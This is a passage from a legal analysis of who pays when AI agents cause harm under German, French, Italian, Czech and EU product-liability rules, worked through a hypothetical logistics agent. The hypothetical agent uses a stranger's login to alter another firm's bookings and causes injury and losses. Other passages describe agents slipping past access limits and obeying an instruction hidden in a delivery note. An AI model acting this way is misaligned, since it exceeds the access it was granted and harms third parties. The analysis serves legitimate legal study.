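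The obvious standard is a reasonable human doing the same job. It works in the cold-store case, because a reasonable dispatcher does not use another company's login, but less well where people and machines fail in different ways. Mayrhofer gives the example of a self-driving system that encounters an unfamiliar road sign in a new country and causes an accident. A human might have stopped and asked a pedestrian what the sign meant, so by the human standard the system drove badly, although it may cause fewer accidents overall than human drivers.

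A court could instead compare the agent with other agents. The German edition of Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner's book on the subject, *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme* (2024), has a section on the "reasonable algorithm". But many agents run on a handful of models and may share the same faults. If most of them used stray logins, an agent that did so would be average, and the victims would lose. Comparing the agent with a well-built one avoids this problem, but it is close to asking whether the product was defective.

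The human standard is probably the better minimum wherever an agent deals with other people's property, systems or permissions. If an agent finds a stranger's password, for example, the stranger is entitled to the same respect for it as if a clerk had found it.

### Beckers and Teubner's proposal

Beckers and Teubner (2023), two private-law scholars, have developed the idea of the software helper furthest. Their *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct* begins with a lawsuit by a Hong Kong investor who used a trading computer called K1. On 14 February 2018 the investor lost over $20 million because of a stop-loss order, which sells automatically when a price falls to a set level. The investor sued the broker for $23 million. They argue that if the broker had met all its own duties, current law would leave the entire loss with the investor.

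Their rule has five conditions:

1. A person or organisation delegates a task to an algorithm.
2. The task requires the algorithm to make its own decisions.
3. The algorithm acts wrongfully, in a way that a programmer could neither foresee nor explain.
4. The act amounts to a breach of a contractual duty or a duty of care in tort.
5. The act causes the damage.

The user then pays as principal, even without fault. Beckers and Teubner hold the user liable because the user chose to delegate and so took on the risk of autonomous decisions. They reject strict liability because it would make the principal pay for any financial loss the algorithm caused, even when the algorithm acted lawfully. If the wholesaler's agent found a cheaper fish supplier, for example, the old supplier would lose money, but nobody would think it deserved compensation. They also consider product liability insufficient,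 because it covers risks in programming, manufacturing and monitoring but leaves gaps where the algorithm's own decision is the problem.

Vicarious liability normally requires a person who caused the harm. Beckers and Teubner, as García-Micó explains in *Book Review*, would therefore give algorithms "limited legal personhood". In tort and contract cases, this means little more than the capacity to perform the principal's duties and to breach them. The agent would not own money or be a defendant. Beckers and Teubner think courts could recognise this capacity without waiting for legislation, as courts have done for some human associations.

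Giving the agent partial personhood may be unnecessary. Huberman's *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (2021) reaches much the same result for the common law by treating autonomous machines as legal agents without any personhood. Whoever deploys the machine would be liable for the wrongful harm it causes in the course of deployment. If the agent matters to the lawsuit only because it did something that would be wrong for a person to do, it's unclear what partial personhood adds, apart from satisfying the wording of section 831.

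Beckers and Teubner's third condition is also odd because, read literally, it would stop the rule from covering a type of misconduct once that type became well known. Since OpenAI's reports, for example, programmers can foresee, at least in general terms, that an agent may use a login it comes across. Victims would have to go back to proving fault or a defect just when operators had the least excuse for being surprised.

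Other scholars object that the proposal puts too much risk on the user, because the manufacturer, or a firm that supplies updates in the background, also shapes what the agent does. Beckers and Teubner reply that each firm should bear the risk it took on, which for the user is the risk of delegation, and that manufacturers remain subject to product liability. This reply is more convincing for a program that the user buys once and configures than for an agent whose model the developer can replace overnight. The wholesaler may not have chosen the version that was running on the day of the accident, even though it chose to delegate.

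The rule also applies only if the algorithm's decision can be separated from the humans' decisions. Where it cannot, Beckers and Teubner would usually make the producer pay first and let it recover shares from the others. For networks of interacting algorithms, they propose a compensation fund. If the dispatcher had worked through every booking with the agent, the injured worker might have to sue the agent's builder instead of the wholesaler, yet the worker has no way of knowing how the dispatcher and the agent divided the work.

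The caterer's position is also uncertain. Beckers and Teubner want compensation to extend beyond bodily injury and property damage, but they want it to follow established principles of tort and contract law. In Germany those principles exclude most pure economic loss.

### Things in custody

Beckers and Teubner's claim that nobody pays if all the humans took care fits German law better than French law. Article 1242(1) of the French code makes people liable for damage done by things in their custody. According to a course by UNJF, a French-language online law university, the drafters probably intended these words only as an introduction to the more specific articles on animals and buildings, but the courts turned them into a general principle. In 1896 the Cour de cassation relied on them after an exploding boiler on a tugboat killed a mechanic. In 1930, after a lorry hit a girl, it held that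 a custodian cannot escape liability by proving they were not at fault. The thing need not be dangerous or defective, and in general only an outside cause, such as force majeure or the victim's own conduct, helps the defendant.

A custodian is whoever has the use, direction and control of the thing. The Cour de cassation formulated this test in 1941, holding that the owner of a stolen car was not its custodian when the thief killed a postman with it. If the cold-store accident happened because an outsider had hijacked the agent, the wholesaler could compare itself with the owner of the stolen car. If the cause was misalignment, the agent may have been just as far out of the wholesaler's control, but no other person had taken over, and the agent cannot be its own custodian. The wholesaler would therefore have difficulty arguing that custody had passed to anybody.

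The victims must also show that the thing played an active part in causing the damage. French courts presume this when a moving object hits somebody. The agent touched neither the worker nor the fish, so the victims would need the booking records to prove that it had changed the queue.

French courts have applied article 1242(1) to gas, smoke and steam, but they have not settled the more basic question of whether software, which has no physical existence, is a thing at all. The French justice ministry's 2017 draft reform of civil liability would have limited the rule to tangible things. A claimant could instead treat the server as the thing, but the server worked perfectly, and a cloud company may well have custody of it.

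Article 2051 of the Italian Civil Code is close to the French rule. Whoever has a thing in custody is liable for the damage it causes unless they prove a fortuitous event. Italian courts do not accept careful conduct alone as proof of one. As in France, it is uncertain whether the article covers pure software.

The Czech Civil Code largely avoids that difficulty, because it defines a thing as anything other than a person that serves people's needs. Section 2937 applies when a thing causes damage by itself, which describes an autonomous agent well. The person who should have supervised the thing must pay, and if nobody can identify that person, the owner must. But a defendant who proves that it did not neglect proper supervision is not liable, so the careful wholesaler would pay nothing. Šustek and Šolc (2025), in *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, consider this rule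 alongside fault and defect for medical AI. They find problems of interpretation and proof in all three, but none that would justify an entirely new regime. That conclusion is easier to accept for patients, who usually have a contract with the hospital, than for strangers like the fish importer.

### Who has custody of an agent on somebody else's server

The wholesaler in the test case probably doesn't own a copy of the agent. It pays a subscription, while the agent runs on the builder's servers and sends requests to a model on the model developer's servers. French courts presume that the owner of a thing is its custodian unless somebody else had the actual use, direction and control of it. That presumption would point to either the builder or the model developer.

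The wholesaler clearly had the use of the agent, which was moving its lorries. It also had some of the direction, because its dispatcher set the goal and it connected the agent to its systems. Control is divided among three parties. The wholesaler can stop the agent or withdraw its access, the builder can change its tools and limits, and the model developer can change how it tends to behave. A judge who thinks of the agent as a hired van will choose the wholesaler, while one who thinks of it as a transport service will choose the builder.

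French law can divide custody of a thing between two firms. In 1956 the Cour de cassation considered a case in which an oxygen cylinder had exploded during delivery. The carrier was moving the cylinder but could not check its contents or how the manufacturer had built it. The decision led to a distinction between custody of a thing's behaviour, which belongs to whoever is using it, and custody of its structure, which can stay with the manufacturer. Courts have mostly reserved the distinction for things with a dynamism of their own, such as exploding bottles and imploding television sets.

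An AI agent has plenty of dynamism, but misalignment does not fit neatly under either structure or behaviour. The agent's tendency to go around obstacles may come from its training, which looks like structure. But the wholesaler told it to cut delays and gave it access to documents containing a password, which looks like behaviour. A careful wholesaler would naturally blame the structure. If it succeeded, the victims might not be able to use article 1242(1) against the builder either, because French courts generally require claims against a producer over a safety defect to be brought under product liability. They could then have to prove a defect, which article 1242(1) does not require.

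### The comparison with animals

Animals are the oldest example of property that acts by itself. Their keepers cannot foresee everything they do, but they benefit from keeping them and cannot pass the blame to the animal. Article 1243 of the French code, as quoted by the Université d'Orléans, makes an animal's owner or user liable for the damage it causes, whether it was in custody or had strayed or escaped. Article 2052 of the Italian code is nearly identical, but expressly allows the defence of a fortuitous event. These articles would suit an agent that got out of its test environment, because the keeper remains liable after an escape.

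Under section 833 of the German Civil Code (BGB), the keeper of an animal that injures a person or damages property is liable regardless of fault. The exception is for domestic animals that serve the keeper's profession, business or livelihood, such as a farmer's guard dog. The keeper of such an animal can avoid liability by proving that they took reasonable care, or that the damage would have happened anyway. The owner of a pet dog does not have this defence. Mayrhofer's *Außervertragliche Haftung für fremde Autonomie* (2023) describes the danger from animals kept for pleasure as, among other things, "unnecessary".

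If agents are compared to animals, the wholesaler's agent is a working animal because it serves the business. An analogy with section 833 would therefore make the wholesaler liable for presumed fault, roughly as section 831 already does. Strict liability under section 833 would apply to a hobbyist who runs an agent at home for fun, who is unlikely to be the defendant that supporters of the comparison have in mind. German courts are also reluctant to extend strict liability by analogy, as the 1970 traffic-light decision shows.

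The comparison with animals has other weaknesses. People have lived with dogs for thousands of years and know roughly how they behave, whereas an agent's behaviour can change with an update. An agent can also reach any system connected to the internet, while a dog can only bite someone nearby, and a firm can run a thousand copies of an agent at once. An agent also has a developer who chose its training for profit and can change the result. The rules on liability for animals do not provide for such a party because animals have no developer.

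Huberman makes the opposite objection, that deploying autonomous machines is not like keeping wild animals because the machines may be safer than the people they replace. This is reasonable for self-driving cars but less persuasive for an agent that breaks into a booking system, because a careful human dispatcher would not have created that risk. The animal rules are probably most useful to judges as evidence that civil codes have long imposed liability for behaviour the defendant neither chose nor foresaw.

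### Who pays for the cold-store accident

France's 1985 law on road accidents and the German rules for vehicle keepers may give the injured worker a separate claim over the lorry. The results below for claims against the wholesaler leave those rules aside and use the same careless and careful versions of the facts as before.

| Rule | Careless wholesaler | Careful wholesaler | What the court must first accept |
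|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 831 by analogy | €265,000 | Nothing | The agent counts as "another person" |
| Germany, section 833 by analogy | €265,000 | Nothing | The agent counts as a working animal |
| France, article 1242(5) by analogy | Up to €665,000 | Up to €665,000 | The agent counts as a helper that can commit a fault |
| France, article 1242(1) | Up to €665,000 | Up to €665,000 | Software is a thing, and the wholesaler has custody |

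In Germany the careless wholesaler owes the same €265,000 as under ordinary fault liability, but the victims are more likely to get it because the wholesaler must prove that it chose, equipped and supervised the agent properly. The victims no longer have to find out who tested the agent or which permissions it had, and if the wholesaler's logs are missing, it will probably lose. The caterer receives nothing, because section 831 requires an act that would itself be a tort, and section 833 covers only injury to people and damage to property.

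In France the wholesaler is liable for all the losses even though it was careful, including whatever part of the caterer's €400,000 is certain and direct. Custody is the easier basis for a French judge to use, because the judge would not have to explain how software can commit a fault, but it is available only if the judge accepts that an intangible thing can be in someone's custody. If the judge decides that the agent builder had custody, the builder owes the money under article 1242(1) and the wholesaler owes nothing. A sensible claimant would therefore sue both firms.

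## Strict liability for running something dangerous

The French custody rule makes the wholesaler liable because it controlled a thing, whether or not the thing was dangerous. Operational strict liability requires danger. It rests on the idea that some activities stay dangerous however well people run them, and that whoever profits from one should pay for its accidents. Legislators wrote these rules with railways, boilers and power lines in mind. A court would have to decide whether running an AI agent is comparable, and the test varies a good deal from code to code.

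### Six clauses of very different severity

Lawyers call all of the following rules strict, although under some of them a careful operator pays nothing.

| Rule | What it covers | How the operator can avoid liability |
|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic, section 2924 | Damage from operating a business or other facility for profit | Proof of all the care that could reasonably be required |
| Italy, article 2050 | Activities dangerous by nature or because of the means used | Proof of all suitable measures to avoid the damage |
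| Estonia, section 1056 | Things and activities that may cause major or frequent damage even when a specialist handles them carefully | Careful conduct is no defence |
| Hungary, section 6:535 | Activities involving considerable danger | Proof of an unavoidable cause outside the scope of the activity |
| Poland, article 435 | Businesses set in motion by natural forces such as steam, gas, electricity or liquid fuel | Force majeure, or the exclusive fault of the victim or an outsider |
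| Czech Republic, section 2925 | Operations whose serious risks due care cannot reasonably exclude in advance | Force majeure from outside, the victim's own act, or an unavoidable act of a third party |

Section 2924 of the Czech *Civil Code* is the closest to fault liability, because an operator who took enough care owes nothing. But the operator must prove that it took enough care. This may decide the case of the worker at the loading bay, because the worker has never seen the wholesaler's logs.

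The Italian article is worded similarly, but Italian courts apply it much more strictly. A defendant can't rely on having followed regulations and industry practice. In practice, it often has to show that an outside event broke the causal link, so a rule that appears to reverse the burden of proof can work almost like liability without fault.

Under the Hungarian rule, a hidden flaw in a machine does not release the operator from liability, because the flaw is internal to the activity. German nuclear law is stricter than any of the six clauses. It makes the operator of a nuclear plant liable even for an accident caused by war or an extraordinary natural disaster, which is about as close as European law comes to liability for causation alone.

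The Polish article shows how badly old wording can fit AI agents. Every AI agent runs on electricity, but almost every business uses electricity, so Polish courts ask whether the business as a whole depends on natural forces. Using office computers is not enough. Once a business qualifies, the courts interpret its "movement" broadly and include activities with no direct link to engines or boilers. A Polish wholesaler that depends on lorries and refrigeration might therefore be strictly liable for harm caused by its scheduling agent, while a consultancy that uses only laptops would not be, even if its agent were far more dangerous.

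### Germany's list and the vehicle keeper

Geistfeld and colleagues divide European strict liability into single instances, general clauses and liability for things. Germany relies on single instances, with separate statutes for railways, pipelines and power lines, aircraft, nuclear plants, genetic engineering, certain environmentally harmful installations and motor vehicles. It has no general clause for dangerous activities.

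German courts have refused to extend strict liability to dangers that no statute covers. In August 1908 a storm tore one of Count Zeppelin's airships from its moorings at Echterdingen, near Stuttgart, and a spectator was among the injured. The Reichsgericht decided in 1912 that the strict liability of railways did not extend to airships. The legislature introduced strict liability for aircraft in 1922. The 1970 traffic-light decision followed the same approach, so a German court is very unlikely to create strict liability for AI agents. Austria also regulates dangerous operations one statute at a time, but its Supreme Court is willing to extend those statutes to comparable dangers.

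Czech law falls between systems that limit strict liability to a list of specific activities and systems that let judges extend it. Bartů explains in *Tort Law* that liability without fault exists only where a statute specifically provides for it. But sections 2924 and 2925 are broad enough that Czech judges can apply them to new technology without reasoning by analogy.

The German list does include one rule that already makes people liable for decisions made by software. Under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act (StVG), the keeper of a motor vehicle is liable if its operation kills or injures somebody or damages property. The keeper is whoever uses the vehicle on their own account and has control over its use, usually the owner. The keeper is liable for an accident caused by brake failure even if the brakes were new. The keeper is not liable if force majeure caused the accident. The keeper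 is also generally not liable if somebody took the vehicle without permission, unless the keeper's carelessness made that possible.

Section 7 applies whether or not a human was driving, so the keeper of an automated car is liable for harm caused by a program that the keeper did not write and cannot inspect. When the German parliament legalized highly and fully automated driving in 2017, it kept this strict liability and doubled the caps for harm caused by an automated driving function. The cap for deaths and injuries in one accident is then €10 million instead of €5 million, and the cap for property damage is €2 million instead of €1 million. A victim who can prove fault may claim more.

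Other countries reach similar results. In Austria, the vehicle owner is liable if an AI system steers a car into an accident, according to the University of Graz. Gregor Christandl, who works there, is studying strict liability for high-risk AI in other fields, such as cancer diagnosis. Czech vehicle operators cannot escape liability for causes that originate in the vehicle's operation, including hidden defects in the material (Dobešová and Hurdík, 2017, *Czech Republic*). An unnoticed tendency that a model picked up in training would be a fairly close equivalent to such a defect.

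The keeper rule works well partly because a car has a number plate, a registered keeper and an insurer, and the victim can find all three without knowing how the software works. Nobody registers AI agents, and it's harder to say when an agent is in operation than when a vehicle is, although vehicles produce disputes too. In April 2026 the Czech Supreme Court applied strict vehicle liability to a combine harvester manoeuvring in a field, despite the argument that the machine was harvesting, not transporting anything (decision published by epravo.cz, a Czech legal news site).

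### Whether running an agent is a dangerous activity

The term "AI agent" covers programs with very different potential for harm. A dental practice might use one to read its calendar and propose appointments. The wholesaler uses one to schedule lorries. An IT-services company might give an agent administrator rights on the servers of 300 clients, including a hospital, so that it can find and repair faults overnight.

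Italian courts applying article 2050 assess the likelihood and potential severity of harm as they stood before the accident. The Estonian clause covers major damage as well as frequent damage, so the risk of a rare catastrophe can be enough. The calendar assistant meets neither test, because at worst patients turn up on the wrong day or one receives another's details. These outcomes are unpleasant but far less serious than a gas explosion.

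The IT agent is a much better candidate for strict liability. A single bad decision could delete backups at hundreds of firms overnight, and a specialist watching the screen might be too slow to stop it. The company would reply that human administrators have held the same access rights for decades and nobody treats IT maintenance as a dangerous activity. This is a fair point, so the victims would have to show what the agent adds to the risk. They could point to its speed and the possibility that every copy makes the same mistake at the same time.

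The logistics agent is the hardest to classify. Its official permissions cover an order book and a transport schedule, and a failure would normally result in a late lorry. It became dangerous by using access that nobody had given it. A court that considers only the agent's task and official permissions will therefore miss the risk that materialised. Considering only the underlying model's abilities would be too broad, because the dentist's assistant may use the same model and would then count as dangerous too.

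A better test is what the agent could realistically reach, given its abilities, its connections and the information available to it. An unprotected login in a delivery document would count towards the danger, as would an open web browser, even if the agent's instructions prohibited using one. However, an operator couldn't determine the classification just by reading its contract, and a judge would need technical evidence of what the agent could reach. The European Parliament's 2020 proposal avoided this problem by relying on a list of high-risk systems.

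Some defendants will argue that these clauses are meant for physical hazards. But for about two decades, until 2018, an Italian statute applied article 2050 to the processing of personal data, so the article can cover an activity that isn't physically dangerous. The example also helps defendants, because it took a statute to bring data processing under the article, and no statute does the same for AI agents.

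### Whether section 2925 describes a misaligned agent

The Czech clause on particularly hazardous operations seems to fit misalignment well. It covers any operation whose risk of serious harm even a careful operator could not reasonably rule out beforehand. Developers have no way to prove that a system built on a language model is free of unwanted aims or methods. Tests offer only limited evidence, and even the large reduction OpenAI measured under its customer controls doesn't rule out the danger.

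On a literal reading, then, an operator that took every precaution may still be running a particularly hazardous operation. Its care would be irrelevant. It could not plead force majeure either, because that requires an outside cause, and the agent's unexpected choice came from the system the operator was running.

The literal reading covers far too much. An article on epravo.cz takes the criterion to mean that science and technology cannot completely exclude serious damage, and observes that this is now true practically everywhere. A restaurant kitchen, for example, can burn down however careful the cook is. If that were enough, section 2925 would apply to most of the cases covered by section 2924, and the legislature would have had little reason to give careful businesses a defence there. "Particularly hazardous" must therefore mean a risk well above the ordinary risk of doing business.

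Employees raise a similar difficulty, because no amount of care can rule out a human dispatcher stealing a password, yet employing dispatchers is not particularly hazardous. This is partly because a dispatcher, unlike an agent, can lose a job or go to prison. A thousand copies of an agent may also share the same fault, whereas human dispatchers differ from one another. These differences suggest that agents can be more dangerous than employees, but not that every agent is.

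The most important argument seems to be about containment. Section 2925 concerns serious damage, not misalignment itself. If an operator can confine an agent so tightly that even a badly misaligned version could do no worse than mix up some appointments, due care does exclude serious damage, and the section does not apply. This excludes the calendar assistant and probably many other office tools. Containment works much less well for the IT agent, because the access it needs to repair a client's server also allows it to destroy the server.

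For the logistics agent, the containment argument depends on the evidence. The careful wholesaler separated its systems, but the agent still got through, using a connection it was allowed to use for something else. Better engineering might have closed that gap, or it may be that nobody can reliably contain such a system. The Hugging Face intrusion does not settle the question, because OpenAI had deliberately switched off its usual safeguards, so the incident shows little about what due care can prevent. If agents keep getting around well-designed limits, however, the defence will become harder to maintain.

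Judges may also hesitate because the rest of section 2925 presumes a particular hazard where an operation runs in a factory-like manner or uses explosive or similarly hazardous substances, which brings chemical plants to mind. Another article on epravo.cz, about a Supreme Court decision on industrial emissions, notes that the source of increased danger must itself have caused the harm, so accidents involving factory vehicles or guard animals don't count, and that courts must assess each plant separately. A wholesaler with an ammonia cooling plant would therefore not be liable under section 2925 for harm caused by its AI agent merely because ammonia is dangerous. The victims would have to show that the agent was itself the source of increased danger.

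*AI a odpovědnost* (2024), a presentation on AI and liability by the Czech technology association ICTU, concluded that AI mostly did not fall under section 2925 at the time. It described the current risk of harm as rather low, except in areas such as autonomous vehicles and healthcare. That was a reasonable view of chatbots in April 2024, but it is a weak guide to an agent with administrator rights at a hospital. A Czech court could sensibly apply section 2925 to the hospital's IT agent today while leaving the wholesaler under section 2924.

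### The Czech hay-bale ruling

Section 2924 covers damage from business operations in general, including damage caused by things used in them. The most important recent ruling on it concerns a bale of hay. For claims about AI agents, the section has the practical advantage that nobody has to decide whether the agent is dangerous, and ICTU considered it the most likely basis for claims about commercial AI.

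On 5 August 2020 the bale rolled off a farmer's sloping meadow onto a road and hit a moving car. The driver and her passenger claimed repair costs and compensation for distress, including fear for a pregnancy. Only about 45,000 Czech crowns (less than €2,000) was still in dispute at the end, but the case went through five judgments. *III. ÚS 3531/25*, the Czech Constitutional Court's decision, sets out how each court classified the accident.

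The district court first treated the bale as a thing that had caused damage by itself, under section 2937, so the couple had to prove that it had started rolling without anyone's help, and they lost. The regional court sent the case back, holding that storing hay was part of the farmer's business. Under section 2924, the farmer now had to prove that he had taken enough care.

In the second round, the district court found that the farmer had positioned the bales against the slope and that the bale in question could not have moved on its own, so a person or perhaps an animal must have set it in motion. The court still ordered the farmer to pay most of the claim. A local road ran along the top of the meadow and a very busy one lay below a steep drop, so the court held that he should have expected somebody might touch the bales and done more than position them against the slope. The regional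 court then ruled out an animal and dismissed the claim because it found that an unknown third party, not farming, had caused the damage.

On 28 January 2026 the Constitutional Court quashed that judgment. It accepted that a third party must have moved the bale, but held that an additional cause does not by itself take the damage outside section 2924. The regional court had relied on case law from the previous civil code, under which an operator could avoid liability only by proving that the damage was caused by an unavoidable event originating outside the operation or by the victim's own conduct. Courts had sometimes interpreted operational damage narrowly because that rule was so severe. Now that an operator can avoid liability by proving sufficient care, courts cannot simply carry over the old restrictions. The regional court must decide the case again and examine what care the farmer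 owed. Šedová (2026) points out in *The Constitutional Court has clarified the rules of liability for damage from operational activities* that the Constitutional Court did not prejudge the outcome.

The ruling is directly relevant to cases where an outsider triggers an agent. Suppose somebody hides an instruction in a delivery note, and the wholesaler's agent obeys it and empties the cold store's booking system. The wholesaler cannot escape liability just by blaming whoever wrote the note. It has to prove that it took all reasonable care, including care against this kind of interference. An agent that reads documents from strangers and can act on other firms' systems is much like a bale on a publicly accessible slope above a busy road. Lynx Legal's *Operator's Liability for Damages Resulting from Business Operations* (2026) similarly advises businesses in sectors including logistics to prepare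 for unauthorised interference.

The Constitutional Court noted that nobody had alleged, let alone proved, that the third party acted intentionally, whereas someone who hides an instruction in a delivery note does act intentionally. The wholesaler could therefore argue that deliberate sabotage breaks the causal link even if a careless push does not. That argument might succeed after an entirely new type of attack, but it is less likely to after a trick that security guides have described for years.

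The same reasoning would apply if the model developer had changed the model overnight. The wholesaler could cite the update as another cause of the accident, but the court would still have to examine how careful the wholesaler had been. In a pure misalignment case, the wholesaler has even less basis for blaming an outside cause, because no outsider interfered with the agent.

### The cold-store accident under Czech, Italian and German rules

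The table shows what the wholesaler would owe under strict liability alone, in the careless and careful versions of the accident. A claim based on fault is also available.

| Rule | Careless wholesaler | Careful wholesaler | What the victims must first establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech section 2924 | €265,000, caterer doubtful | Probably nothing | The damage came from the wholesaler's operations |
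| Czech section 2925 | €265,000, caterer doubtful | €265,000, caterer doubtful | Running the agent is particularly hazardous |
| Italian article 2050 | €265,000 to €665,000 | Probably €265,000 to €665,000 | Running the agent is a dangerous activity |
| German StVG, section 7 | €60,000 | €60,000 | The wholesaler is the keeper of the lorry |

Under section 2924, the careful wholesaler would have to prove its two months of tests, its restrictions on access and its alert. That would probably be enough, but the wholesaler could not be as confident as under ordinary fault liability. In the hay-bale case, an expert considered the farmer's method usual and adequate, but the district court still expected more. A Czech judge could be just as demanding about the stray password and the open connection.

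Section 2925 would make this inquiry unnecessary, because care is no defence. It also has an unusual rule that if an operation has clearly and significantly increased the risk of damage, but other causes are possible, the court awards compensation in proportion to the probability that the operation caused the damage. If the evidence left a 30% chance that a human intruder had changed the bookings, the worker and the two owners of the food could receive 70% of their losses, or €185,500.

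The caterer's claim is doubtful under both Czech sections. The general fault rule protects rights such as life, health and property, but it protects other interests mainly through statutes designed for that purpose. If Czech courts apply the same limit to operational liability, the caterer will bear the €400,000 loss.

In Italy the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the court regards scheduling lorries with an agent as dangerous. If it does, even the careful wholesaler will have difficulty avoiding liability, because blocking the connection would have prevented the accident, and such a simple measure looks suitable. Otherwise article 2050 does not apply, and the victims have to rely on fault or on the rule about things in custody. The caterer's position is no clearer under article 2050 than under the general fault rule, because both require unjust damage.

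German law imposes strict liability for operating the lorry but not for running the agent. The injured worker can claim €60,000 from the lorry's keeper under section 7 StVG, even though the accident happened on private premises. This strict liability does not apply if the worker was helping to operate the vehicle, for example by guiding the driver into the bay. Otherwise, if the wholesaler is the keeper, it must pay however carefully it supervised its software. The fish importer cannot claim under section 7 for the €200,000 of stock it lost because of the same change to the bookings, since no lorry damaged the fish.

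## Product liability for the agent's manufacturer

If the claims against the wholesaler fail, the victims can still sue the firm that built the agent. Under product liability, they must prove that the agent was defective, but not that the firm was careless. The law is far from settled on what counts as a defect in a program that chooses how to carry out its task.

The rules come from the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (the 2024 Product Liability Directive), which replaces a 1985 directive. Member states must write it into their own law. It covers products that firms market or put into service after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*). In this example, the wholesaler's agent came onto the market a week after that date.

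### Software as a product

Lawyers argued for decades about whether software was a product under the old rules, but Article 4 of the new directive lists it by name. Recital 13, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, clarifies that this applies whether customers install the software or use it through the cloud. The wholesaler's subscription is therefore covered, and the victims avoid the French dispute about whether something intangible can be a thing in custody.

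Information, however, is not a product, so Recital 13 excludes the content of media files and e-books, as well as mere source code. The cold-store agent caused damage by running rather than by conveying information, so it counts as a product. A chatbot that gives a fishmonger bad advice about freezer temperatures is harder to classify. The European Law Institute, a non-profit that drafts model laws, devoted a supplement, *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime*, to this kind of problem.

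The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the agent builder had used a model that volunteers published for free, the builder, not the volunteers, would be liable for a defect in that model. Software that costs no money can still be commercial, for instance if the supplier takes personal data in return and uses that data for more than improving the software's security or compatibility.

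### Who counts as the manufacturer

Under the directive, a manufacturer is anyone who develops a product (even for their own use), has one designed, or puts their own name or trademark on it. The agent builder plainly qualifies. If a logistics company had put its logo on the builder's agent and sold it to the wholesaler, that company would also be a manufacturer, even though it wrote none of the code. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses this point for firms that sell agents under their own brand, and notes that no contract clause will protect them against a victim's claim.

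The model developer counts as the manufacturer of a component. It is liable if the builder integrated the model into the agent and the model made the agent defective. The builder is also liable in that case, so a victim can sue without first working out which layer of the software failed.

Many agents come from outside the EU. The importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative are then liable alongside the manufacturer. If there is neither in the EU, liability extends to the fulfilment service provider, a firm that does things like storing and dispatching the goods. These rules suit physical goods better than software. A program sold over the internet from California needs no warehouse, and if the wholesaler subscribes to it directly, there may be no importer, because the wholesaler does not supply the agent to anyone else. The injured worker might then have to pursue an American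 company.

A European reseller would make this easier. The worker could ask the reseller to name either a liable firm in the EU or its own supplier, and the reseller would itself be liable if it did not do so within a month.

### The test of defect

Under article 7 of the European Union directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The relevant expectations are those of the public at large. This standard suits the cold-store victims, who never chose the agent and had no particular expectations of it. The agent cut delays, as its builder promised, but that is irrelevant because the test concerns safety rather than performance.

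When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider all the circumstances, including several that the directive lists. One is reasonably foreseeable use, which includes misuse that is not unreasonable. It is probably foreseeable that a hurried dispatcher will tell the agent to cut delays "whatever it takes". Another is the effect other products can have on this one, which matters for an agent designed to work with other software. Instructions and presentation also count, but a warning cannot make an unsafe product safe, so a warning in the manual that the agent might use passwords it finds would not protect the manufacturer from liability.

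The directive also takes into account a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features. Today's agents learn only in a loose sense, since the underlying model typically stays fixed between updates. But an agent can save notes for later sessions, write small programs for itself and connect to new tools. A court could well regard these as new features, even if the model has not changed.

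Recital 32 goes furthest, because it keeps a manufacturer responsible for the harm that results when its product is designed to be able to "develop unexpected behaviour", which comes close to a description of misalignment. Recitals only help to interpret the articles, however, and article 10 still requires the claimant to prove a defect. Read literally, the recital would make the manufacturer liable whenever an agent caused harm by behaving unexpectedly. The more cautious reading is that unpredictability does not excuse an unsafe product, and that a court would still have to find that the agent was less safe than people could expect.

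The new directive also changes the date as of which a court assesses the product. The 1985 directive used the date the product went into circulation. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, explains that the new directive relaxes this rule to account for the manufacturer's continued control. A manufacturer that can update its agent keeps control of it, so the court would ask what safety people could expect on the day of the accident. After the Hugging Face intrusion, people could arguably expect some protection against agents using stray logins.

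### One bad act from a generally safe agent

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the builder's agent has handled ten million bookings for all its customers and used a login without permission in three of them. The builder will describe this as an excellent record, but the injured worker will reply that one of those three bookings put them in hospital.

*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, a 2025 paper that draws on US law, distinguishes manufacturing defects, where one item departs from the normal production process, from design defects, which affect every item. A glass bottle that explodes usually has a manufacturing defect, because it differs from the bottles next to it. The cold-store agent was the same program that every other customer had, and it went wrong because of the situation it was in. The worker therefore has to argue that the design was defective.

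That makes the first case harder to win and the later ones easier. Under Recital 30, courts should be able to find a product defective because it belongs to the same series as one already proved defective. This idea comes from litigation over pacemakers, and the recital links it to products that are expected to be especially safe, so a court might not extend it to scheduling software. If a court did, a single judgment could help everyone harmed by a copy of the same software.

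In 2009 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a rather similar machine, a car whose side airbags had inflated on rough ground without a collision. The fact that airbags save lives overall did not decide the case. The court asked whether the manufacturer could have prevented the misfire with a safer design that was technically available and reasonable. If not, the manufacturer had to weigh the risk against the benefit and at least warn drivers.

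An agent's decisions are more varied than an airbag's, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that proving a defect in complex, adaptive systems will raise problems of interpretation. The problem predates today's agents. Jean-Sébastien Borghetti's essay *How can Artificial Intelligence be Defective?* appeared in a volume edited by Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer (2018). A court can choose from at least three tests for a defect, and they require very different evidence.

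| Yardstick | What the worker must prove | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| A careful human | What the agent did, and that a careful dispatcher would not have done it | Mostly in the cold store's booking records |
| Another agent | That a comparable agent or a feasible safer design would have avoided the act | In expert tests and the builder's design files |
| The whole fleet's record | That the agent causes such harm more often than people are entitled to expect | Almost entirely with the builder |

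Comparing the agent with a human is by far the cheapest test for the worker. But it judges a single act, while liability under the directive depends on the safety of the product. The test can therefore be too strict on an agent that is safer overall than people are. It can also be too lenient. If an agent could have checked 4,000 bookings for a conflict in a second, it is a weak defence that a tired dispatcher would have missed the conflict too.

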